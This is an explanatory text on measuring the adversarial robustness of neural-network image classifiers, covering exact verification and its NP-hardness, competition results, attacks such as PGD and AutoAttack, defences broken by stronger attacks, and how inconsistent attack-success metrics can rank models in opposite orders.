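*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition test set that turns 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses like "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Two more units per variable can detect inputs that are neither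 0 nor 1. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses then needs only 700 hidden units.

A fast method for every verification problem would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which makes verification NP-hard. No known algorithm for 3-SAT avoids exponential time in the worst case. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier proofs that finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-complete.

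Typical cases can be far easier. One network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs, but at a budget of 0.1 only about 121 of them, on average, could be either on or off. That still allows around 10³⁶ combinations, yet for more than 95% of the images the solver finished without branching, because the bounds it computed beforehand were tight enough.

Tjeng and colleagues reduce the computation needed for those bounds by starting with interval arithmetic and using the slower linear programs only for units whose state is still undetermined. They also drop any wrong class whose logit provably cannot become the largest.

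### Exact robust accuracy on handwritten digits

With this method, Tjeng and colleagues reported the first exact robust accuracies for classifiers of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They compared the exact values with the results of projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used, and with the best certificates then available. The table gives their error rates converted to accuracies.

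| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier certificate | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | 0.1 | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% | 3.7 s |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% | 3.5 s |
| Same design | 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% | 7.3 s |
| Same design | 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% | 5.1 s |
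| Same design | 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% | 5.1 s |

(The four convolutional networks share a design, but each was trained for its own budget, so these rows are not points on one robustness curve.)

Every exact value lies between the certificate and the attack result, as it must. The attack was off by only 0.27 percentage points for the convolutional network at a budget of 0.1, but by 9.76 points at 0.4. At 0.4, PGD failed to find an adversarial example that existed within the budget for nearly one test image in ten. The certificates were off by more, up to 13.5 points. Without the exact values, an evaluator could not tell how much of the gap between the attack result and the certificate came from each.

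PGD mostly failed on images whose smallest adversarial change was almost as large as the budget. Tjeng and colleagues note that this suggests one could make a network look robust when it is not by training it so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget.

Certificates did worse on networks not trained to be robust. For networks with 20 units per layer, the best lower bound on the smallest ℓ∞ change that produced a chosen wrong label was less than half the true value.

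The number of units is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. A convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs took 46 seconds per image, while a fully connected one with 500 took 312 seconds and left 16% of the images undecided after the limit of 20 minutes each. Both had about 300 open units on average, but the solver could rule out about seven of the nine wrong digits in advance for the larger network and none for the smaller one. Because of the undecided images, the robust accuracy of the smaller network could be anywhere from 69.19% to 85.64%. Setting its least important weights to zero (80% of those in one layer and 25% in the other) lowered clean accuracy by 0.04 points and narrowed the range to between 81.74% and 84.97%.

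The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At a budget of 8/255, the verifier placed the network's robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, which is nearly exact. But its clean accuracy was only 27.07%, too low for most practical uses.

### What verifiers could decide in 2026

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) count eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It runs branch and bound on graphics processors and computes its bounds from linear functions that enclose each unit.

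Almost a third of the cases behind that figure came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN decided all of them. Many of the other cases concern aircraft controllers, databases or power grids rather than an ε-ball around an image. The image benchmarks give a better idea of the limits of verification.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
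|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 80% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 61.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 100% |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its 18 cases let the adversary change only one pixel. For the other three benchmarks, the designers had removed images that a quick method could prove robust, so the percentages would be higher on ordinary test images. The transformers were hard to verify even though the budget was only 1/255 and their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

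Whole test sets give a better picture of worst-case performance than selected cases do. Ladner and colleagues include results for six convolutional networks trained to make proofs easier. A team ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 checks ran out of time. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 83.54% was provably robust on 66.04% of the images at a budget of 2/255, and another 6.58% remained undecided. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%. A network of the same design had a much narrower range at 8/255, from 35.49% to 36.83%, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 57.19%.

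The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD before it attempts a proof. It found 33 counterexamples in the CIFAR-100 cases, as many as α,β-CROWN. In the TinyImageNet cases, it found 35 and α,β-CROWN found 38. PGD thus missed few of the known errors, although the 63 cases that α,β-CROWN left open may contain more. But on a synthetic benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from standard attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

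Exact values for small networks are not direct evidence about networks that are too large to solve. An attack that comes within a point of the exact value on a small digit classifier may miss by much more on a large network, where nobody can compute the exact value to check. Massena and colleagues say that computing worst-case performance exactly is infeasible in practice, and observe that even the leading competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

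### Rounding errors and wrong answers

The mathematics of verification assumes real numbers, but computers round the results of arithmetic. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs that add the same network's terms in a different order can therefore classify an input very close to the decision boundary differently. This can matter when the worst-case margin is as small as 0.0000001, though it hardly matters at 0.1.

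Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make a robust case count as non-robust, so two contradictory answers might both have been correct. Since 2026 the altered input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output counts as an error only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's claim of robustness. This rule still does not settle borderline cases for every implementation.

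Ordinary bugs caused more trouble. The organisers recorded 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from one early-stage tool, 94 from the fourth-placed NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its authors built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

False claims of robustness are harder to catch than false counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported that all 200 cases were robust, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No other tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that all 200 predictions are robust.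 The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply a proof with every claim of robustness.

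## Searching for the worst case by sampling and by attack

When a network is too large to verify, evaluators look for the worst case by trying altered inputs. The score at any input X̃ in the ε-ball is an upper bound on the minimum:

$$h_\epsilon(X,Y) \le h(f(\tilde X),Y)$$

If a classifier makes even one wrong prediction on an allowed image, h_ε is 0 for that image. When a search finds no error, however long it ran, the evaluator doesn't know whether more searching would find one, as Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*. Salvatore and colleagues treat the accuracy that remains after a strong attack as an upper bound on robust accuracy, since someone may later invent a stronger attack.

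The bound holds only if the altered input lies in the ball, and evaluation software usually checks this. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides a worked example with its code in which the program prints the largest change it made (0.03137, or 8/255) and confirms that all colour values are still between 0 and 1.

### Why random changes miss the minimum

The simplest search draws changes at random, but most of their effects cancel, as in the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights. If each weight is 1, the worst ℓ∞ change moves the score by 3,072ε, while a typical random-sign change moves it by about 55ε. A typical uniform draw from the ball moves it by about 32ε, because most inputs then change by less than the full budget.

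Drawing more random changes hardly helps, because a random-sign change has less than a 1 in 10¹⁶⁶ chance of reaching even half of the worst shift. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms.

Suppose the classifier's margin on some image is 307ε, a tenth of the worst shift. An adversary can then change the prediction with a tenth of the budget, yet a random-sign change at the full budget succeeds only about once in 67 million draws. An evaluator who tries 10,000 such changes will almost certainly see no error. The same cancellation occurs in a neural network wherever it is close to linear across the ball.

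### Probabilistic robustness

Random sampling is a good way to answer a different question, which is how much of the ball contains errors. Write q for the failure share, the probability that the model misclassifies a point X′ drawn uniformly from the ball:

$$q = \mathbb{P}_{X' \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{B}_p^\epsilon(X))}\big(\text{the model's label for } X' \ne Y\big)$$

A prediction is probabilistically robust if q is at most a tolerance κ, which Mu and Lim define as between 0 and 1/2. The linear classifier above would meet any practical tolerance at a budget where its worst-case accuracy is 0. The two measures also disagree when the model gets the original image wrong but is right almost everywhere else in the ball. The image then counts as probabilistically robust, although h_ε is 0.

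A sample without failures gives a bound on q. If the true failure share is q, the chance that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

$$q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 10,000 random draws from the ball produce no error, we can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most 0.03% of the ball. This bound is useful if the changes come from a noisy camera, but less so against an adversary, who needs only one point where the model fails. The ball around a CIFAR image at 8/255 contains 17³⁰⁷² images, and 0.03% of that is a number with 3,777 digits.

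Mu and Lim compare six quantities that researchers use to describe robustness. They call the worst-case version intractable, since even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours. They object to the probabilistic version because someone has to justify the tolerance κ, and because no finite sample can establish for certain that q is below it. Evaluators therefore add another parameter, α, for the probability that q exceeds κ after all, and the resulting claim (a probability about a probability) is hard to interpret.

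Their alternative, tower robustness, uses hypothesis tests and is named after the tower law of probability. Under this law, averaging over each image's ball and then over the images gives the same result as averaging over all pairs of image and change at once. An evaluator can therefore estimate a model's average failure share by drawing images and changes together, without setting a tolerance for each image. This average can still be close to zero when the worst case is a total failure.

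### Projected gradient descent

An attack uses information about the model to choose the next input. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists how quickly the loss changes as each input value increases slightly.

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
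3. Move every input value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the edge of the ball. For images, also keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

For an ℓ∞ budget, steps 2 to 4 amount to a single formula, in which Π is the projection back into the ball:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\big[\,x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),Y)\big)\big]$$

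(Since the attack increases the loss, "ascent" would be the more accurate name.)

We can illustrate the method with the linear classifier that has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a clean margin of 1.2. The budget is 0.4, the step is 0.25, and the loss is any function that rises as the margin falls.

| Stage | Change to the input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) | 2.0 |
| After step 1 | (0.05, 0.15, −0.05) | 1.125 |
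| After step 2 | (−0.2, 0.4, −0.3) | 0.25 |
| After step 3, before projection | (−0.45, 0.65, −0.55) | outside the ball |
| After step 3, projected | (−0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | −0.2 |

The attack ends at −0.2, the exact minimum from the formula. It would reach this minimum from any starting point because a linear model's slopes are the same everywhere.

With other models, PGD's result depends on where it starts. The two-unit network that illustrated exact verification has a true worst-case margin of 0.1, at x = −0.4, but its margin is constant at 0.5 to the right of x = 0. If PGD starts there, the gradient is zero, so the input never moves and the attack returns 0.5. If it starts to the left of 0, it reaches the minimum. A random start is on the flat side half of the time, so one run has a 50% chance of missing the minimum, and five independent runs have about a 3% chance of all missing it. For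 a large network, nobody knows what fraction of starting points leads to the minimum.

The step size also limits how far an attack can search. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates training examples with ten steps of 2/255 at a budget of 8/255. These steps can move a value by up to 20/255 in total, enough to cross the ball, which is 16/255 wide. Ten steps of 0.5/255 could move it by only 5/255. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that is exact for linear classifiers, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

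### The surrogate loss

Accuracy has no useful gradient, so PGD increases a surrogate loss instead, usually cross-entropy. The input with the highest cross-entropy is not always one that the model gets wrong, as the earlier cat photograph example showed.

With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below ln 2 (0.69) means the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction must be right. A loss above ln 10 (2.30) means the correct class has a probability below one tenth, so some other class has a higher one and the prediction must be wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. With two classes, both limits are ln 2, so this uncertain range disappears.

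A loss based on the margin avoids this. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Apart from ties, the margin is negative exactly when the model misclassifies the input, so a perfect search for its minimum would find an error if one existed.

Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. Multiply all the logits of a network by 1,000. The largest logit stays the largest, so every decision and the robust accuracy are unchanged. But logits of 2, 1 and −1 become 2,000, 1,000 and −1,000, and the computer rounds the probability of the first class to exactly 1. If that class is correct, the loss and its gradient are both zero, and PGD stays where it started. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss solves this by dividing the margin by another gap between logits. In the form that Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in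 *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, give, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_Y - \max_{i\ne Y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits above, with the first class correct, the value is −1/3 both before and after the multiplication.

### Segmentation: effort spent on lost pixels

The mismatch is worse in segmentation, where the loss is an average over all pixels. Suppose an image has two classes and 100 pixels. The model misclassifies ten pixels, giving the correct class a probability of 0.05, and barely gets twenty others right, with a probability of 0.55. One change to the image lowers the correct-class probability of the ten wrong pixels to 0.0001, which raises the total cross-entropy by 62 but leaves pixel accuracy unchanged. Another lowers that of the twenty uncertain pixels to 0.45, which raises the total cross-entropy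 by only 4 but lowers pixel accuracy by 0.20. An attack that maximizes the average loss would make the first change, because it raises the loss about 15 times as much.

Two variants of PGD change the weight of each pixel to prevent this. SegPGD, which Gu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives currently correct pixels a weight of 1 − λ and wrong ones a weight of λ, with

$$\lambda = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

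at step t of T. At the start λ is 0, so only the correct pixels count. By the last of 20 steps it has risen to 0.475 and the two groups count almost equally. The wrong pixels have to return at some point, because an attack that ignored them to the end might let them become correct again.

CosPGD, from Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, replaces this schedule with a continuous weight. It weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer written as ones and zeros, so a pixel's weight falls as the model becomes more wrong about it.

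The next table shows the effect on three pixels with two classes. Each entry is the slope of a pixel's loss with respect to the logit of its correct class, multiplied by the pixel's weight. For plain cross-entropy, the slope has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. In the CosPGD column, the weight is constant within the step.

| Pixel | p | Plain PGD | SegPGD, first step | SegPGD, last of 20 steps | CosPGD |
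|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Barely right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Already wrong | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In plain PGD, the pixel that is already wrong has more than twice the influence of the one that is barely right. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient at each input value, so the pixel with more influence often determines the direction of the change. CosPGD gives the barely right pixel more influence throughout the attack, and SegPGD does so in the early steps.

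Both attacks are designed to reduce pixel accuracy. For another metric, such as the false negative rate on polyp pixels, errors on background pixels don't help the adversary, so the attack should give those pixels no weight. An mIoU computed over a whole dataset raises further problems because the images no longer have separate scores.

### AutoAttack and the worst result for each image

Any single attack has blind spots, so evaluators combine several. The standard combination for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It has four components:

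- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on cross-entropy that adjusts its own step size and returns to the best point found so far.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with the DLR loss.
- FAB looks for the nearest misclassified point instead of the highest loss. It uses gradients to estimate where the decision boundary lies, and steps back towards the original image to keep the change small.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help.

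The components fail for different reasons. Square Attack is usually the weakest against an ordinary network, but it still works when the gradients are zero or misleading.

An ensemble of attacks takes the worst result for each image. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B on images 3 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under A alone and 50% under B alone. But seven images have a known adversarial example, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%. In general, the average of the per-image minima is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it is never higher than the lowest average from a single attack.

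AutoAttack saves computation in finding the per-image minimum by running its components in sequence, each only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. An example from Croce and colleagues uses two of the four components on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. The network classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those, and APGD-DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The upper bound on worst-case accuracy therefore fell from 92% to 54% and then to 52%. A basic PGD attack from another library had given a bound of 58%.

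The same network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 59.53% on the full test set. This is higher than the 52% on 50 images, even though the full attack is stronger, because a sample that small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The 52% is an upper bound only for those 50 images.

Luo and colleagues tested networks with the same architecture, trained by several methods, so readers can see what each attack adds. These are four of their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent. "Margin attack" means the Carlini–Wagner attack.

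| Training method | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 57.87 | 56.64 | 54.60 | 51.85 |
| AWP | 57.80 | 57.07 | 54.82 | 51.90 |
| SGLR | 57.53 | 56.66 | 54.28 | 52.07 |
| HICAT (the paper's own) | 61.87 | 61.11 | 56.59 | 54.56 |

Forty extra steps of PGD lowered the figures by about one point, and the margin attack lowered them by a further two to four and a half points. For these networks, the choice of attack and its loss mattered more than a longer search. An evaluator who saw the PGD results level off after 50 steps could easily have concluded that the search was complete, even though the bound for HICAT was still at least 6.55 points too high.

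The first three methods are also in the opposite order under AutoAttack. The differences between them are too small to take seriously, but the reversal illustrates Mu and Lim's warning that a ranking by attack results may not match the ranking by true robustness. The ranking becomes less reliable as the gap between an attack's result and the minimum varies more from model to model.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether a single best attack exists. They broke known attacks into parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The parts were four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimizers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables. On seven datasets, they compared each attack with the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at the same budget. The best attack depended heavily on the data, the norm and whether the model had been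 trained for robustness. A fixed ensemble of attacks can therefore be strong on the models its designers had in mind and weaker on others.

### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Many published defences made the search harder but barely changed the minimum. For example, a defence might round each colour value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. The output is then flat nearly everywhere as the input varies, so PGD receives a gradient of zero, but the adversarial images still exist. An attacker can search for them by running the model with the rounding in place but computing the gradient as though the rounding step returned its input unchanged. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation.

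Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and named the general problem "obfuscated gradients". They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust against fully informed attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

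Croce and Hein then showed that standard tests could catch many of the same errors. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10 points. In the same year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recent defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the defences' designers had followed the advice to try adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, but they had not searched hard enough.

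Public rankings from late 2020 show how large such errors can be. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed four published defences with clean accuracies between 89% and 94% on CIFAR-10. Their robust accuracies were 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, almost the same as the 0.00% of an undefended network. The older network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on adversarial examples from PGD, had 44.04%.

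A recent defence shows why such cases are hard to judge. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the last layer of a robust network with a rule that picks the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's internal features. The prototypes depend partly on the original layer's decisions about the other images in the same batch. When one of those decisions flips, the prototypes jump, and the gradient before the jump is a poor predictor of what happens after it. Wang found that an early version, which used only these batch prototypes, had no genuine robustness and only disrupted the attack.

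Wang tested the final version with adversarial images created on two smoother stand-in models, one of them the original network, and also ran Square Attack, which needs no gradients, directly on the defended model. The best CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while its clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. This test was more careful than those used on most of the broken defences, but the comparison is uneven because the original network was attacked using its own gradients, whereas most attacks on the new one were created on stand-ins. Some of the 2.3-point gain could therefore come from a weaker search rather than higher worst-case accuracy.

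### Current upper bounds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The RobustBench leaderboard tries to exclude such cases. Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness at prediction time and do not run an optimization loop to produce their output. They argue that models that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, but if someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard uses the lower accuracy. This happened with five entries from 2020, though the differences were small. The top entry was listed at 65.87%, the figure from its own paper, because AutoAttack had reduced its accuracy only to 65.88%.

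Some of the older entries used a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Since worst-case performance never rises as the budget grows, their robust accuracy at 8/255 is the same or lower.

The highest robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ is 73.71%, for a very large convolutional network from 2024 with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Wang still ranked it first in June 2026. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network gets 6.32% of the test images wrong without any attack, and attacks have found errors for another 19.97%. For the remaining 73.71%, nobody has found an allowed change that causes an error. The best verified network mentioned earlier for this budget has a robust accuracy of at most 36.83%, but nearly all of that is proven.

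ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, has a smaller standard budget of 4/255. Wang names a Swin-L transformer as the leader in June 2026 and measured its clean accuracy at 78.5% and its robust accuracy at 58.3%. The robust accuracy comes from a shortened test and is not the leaderboard score.

The shortened test saved computing time in three ways. For CIFAR, Wang used a quarter of the test images. The attacks ran for 40 steps instead of 100, and FAB was left out because it had posed no threat to these models. Wang estimates that the results are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. Four CIFAR-10 networks appear in both places:

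| Network | Wang's shortened test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 74.1% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 71.3% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 67.7% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2022) | 58.0% | 57.61% |

Leaving out an attack can only raise the upper bound on robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, and shorter searches usually raise it too. Testing fewer images can move the result either way. With 2,500 of the 10,000 images, chance alone could shift a robust accuracy near 74% by about 1.5 points, three times the estimated bias. The choice of images also affects clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attacks. The WideResNet-28-10 scored 92.9% on Wang's images and 92.16% on the full set. A shortened test is adequate for comparing similar models on the same images, but its result is not a strict upper bound for the whole test set.

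Scionis and colleagues point out that even the full AutoAttack does not show how far its result lies above the true minimum. Their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks matched or outperformed it on most of the 13 defences they tested.

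## Why a reported drop under attack differs from the worst case

An attack on a test set alters each input. Some papers report the performance that remains, while others report the performance lost or the share of attacks that succeeded. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders, even on the same test.

### Five figures from one attack

Write P₀ for clean performance and P_a for performance under attack, both averaged over N test inputs:

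$$P_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h\big(f(\tilde X_i), Y_i\big)$$

The absolute drop is the difference between the two, and the relative drop is that difference as a share of clean performance:

$$\text{absolute drop} = P_0 - P_a, \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{P_0 - P_a}{P_0}$$

For classifiers, many papers also report an attack success rate (ASR) or a conditional accuracy. In their usual forms, both cover only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If there are n₀ such inputs and the model still gets n₁ of them right afterwards, then

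$$\text{ASR} = \frac{n_0 - n_1}{n_0}, \qquad \text{conditional accuracy} = \frac{n_1}{n_0} = 1 - \text{ASR}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) equals the relative drop in performance if every input the model got wrong before the attack is still wrong after it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ensure this by attacking only the inputs the model initially got right. Performance under attack is then P_a = P₀ × (1 − ASR), where P₀ is performance before the attack.

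The CIFAR-10 network that Luo and colleagues trained with their HICAT method has a clean accuracy of 85.92% and 54.56% under AutoAttack, an absolute drop of 31.36 percentage points. If the inputs it misclassifies without an attack stay misclassified under attack, the relative drop and the success rate are both 36.5%, and the conditional accuracy is 63.5%.

Accuracy under attack, the drop in accuracy and the attack success rate all rank attacks on a single model in the same order, as long as inputs the model already gets wrong stay wrong under attack. Clean accuracy is the same for every attack, so the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy also has the largest drop and the highest success rate. The choice of measure matters when someone compares different models or takes figures from different papers.

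### One name, several denominators

Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that papers disagree on whether a model must classify the original input correctly before its altered version can count as an adversarial example. Papers still disagree, so they calculate attack success rates with different denominators.

Zimmerli, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, divide by the number of initially correct inputs, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which concerns models that recognise radio devices by their signals, instead divides the number of wrong predictions after the attack by the total number of test signals, so errors the model would have made anyway count as successes. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, also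 divide by all inputs but count every change of label, including from one wrong label to another.

"Adversarial accuracy" is just as ambiguous. For Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues it is a share of all inputs, whereas Holistic AI's *Metrics*, a page of documentation for a software toolkit, defines it as a share of the initially correct ones. The HICAT network would get these values under each definition, assuming that wrong inputs stay wrong:

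| Name | Definition used by | What counts | Divided by | HICAT network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues; Zimmerli and colleagues | right before, wrong after | inputs right before | 36.5% |
| Success rate | the radio study | wrong after | all inputs | 45.4% |
| Attack success rate | Djilani and colleagues | label changed | all inputs | 31.4% to 45.4% |
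| Adversarial accuracy | Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | right before and after | all inputs | 54.6% |
| Adversarial accuracy | Holistic AI | right before and after | inputs right before | 63.5% |

The range in the third row depends on how many of the initially wrong images switch to another wrong label.

The number of attempts per input can change the figure even more. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions about text and images, tries several altered candidates for each input and reports two success rates. The sample-level rate is the share of inputs for which at least one candidate causes an error, and the candidate-level rate is the share of all candidates that cause one. If exactly one of five candidates works on every input, the sample-level rate is 100% and the candidate-level rate is 20%. Worst-case performance depends on whether any allowed change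 causes an error, so the sample-level rate is the relevant one here. The candidate-level rate better describes an attacker who gets a single try.

### A weak attack gives a small drop

A reported drop belongs to the attack that produced it. The score on any altered input in the ball is at least h_ε, so

$$h(f(X),Y) - h(f(\tilde X),Y) \;\le\; h(f(X),Y) - h_\epsilon(X,Y)$$

The left side is the drop the attack achieved, and the right side is the largest drop possible at that budget. The reported drop is therefore a lower bound on the largest possible drop, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. The HICAT network, for example, loses 24.05 points under ten steps of PGD, 7.31 fewer than under AutoAttack.

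Djilani and colleagues found much larger differences among black-box attacks, in which the adversary cannot see inside the target model. One of these, LGV, builds adversarial images on a stand-in model and tries them on the target. Its success rate was 87.39% against an ordinary ImageNet network and 2.17% against one with a defence from 2020. The second rate could be low because the defended network has few adversarial examples, or because LGV is bad at finding them.

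The success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several stand-ins with queries to the target, can depend heavily on the stand-ins. It was 1.26% against the most robust models, but rose to 12.55% against the same models when Djilani and colleagues used robust networks as stand-ins. A paper that reported only 1.26% would have shown about a tenth of the damage the attack could do with better stand-ins, and even 12.55% is only a lower bound on the worst case.

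Differences in effort also undermine comparisons across papers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that researchers test attacks on different models, with inconsistent implementations and unequal computing budgets. If one defence loses 10 points under a short attack and another loses 15 under a long one, those figures don't show which would lose more under the same attack.

### Two models in opposite orders

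Even when an attack finds every possible error, the drop in accuracy differs from worst-case performance because it also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. Suppose that, at some budget, such an attack lowers model A's accuracy from 95% to 60% and model B's from 62% to 55%, and that inputs each model already got wrong stay wrong. Model A's accuracy drops by 35 points and model B's by 7, but model A has the higher worst-case accuracy.

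| Figure | Model A | Model B | More robust by this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy | 60% | 55% | A |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 7 points | B |
| Relative drop | 36.8% | 11.3% | B |
| Success rate among initially correct inputs | 36.8% | 11.3% | B |
| Conditional accuracy | 63.2% | 88.7% | B |
| Wrong after the attack, among all inputs | 40% | 45% | A |

Two of these rows could appear in papers as "attack success rate", and they rank the models differently.

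A is the better choice for a user who wants correct answers, however common attacks are. B's accuracy drops less under attack because it starts lower. If an adversary attacks a random share s of the inputs, A's accuracy in percent is 95 − 35s and B's is 62 − 7s, so A leads by 33 points when no inputs are attacked and by 5 when all are.

A classifier that gives every image the same label has no drop. The CIFAR-10 network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at 8/255 loses at most 4.67 points from a clean accuracy of 27.07%. The HICAT network loses 31.36 points, but it classifies twice as many images correctly under AutoAttack as the verified network does on clean images.

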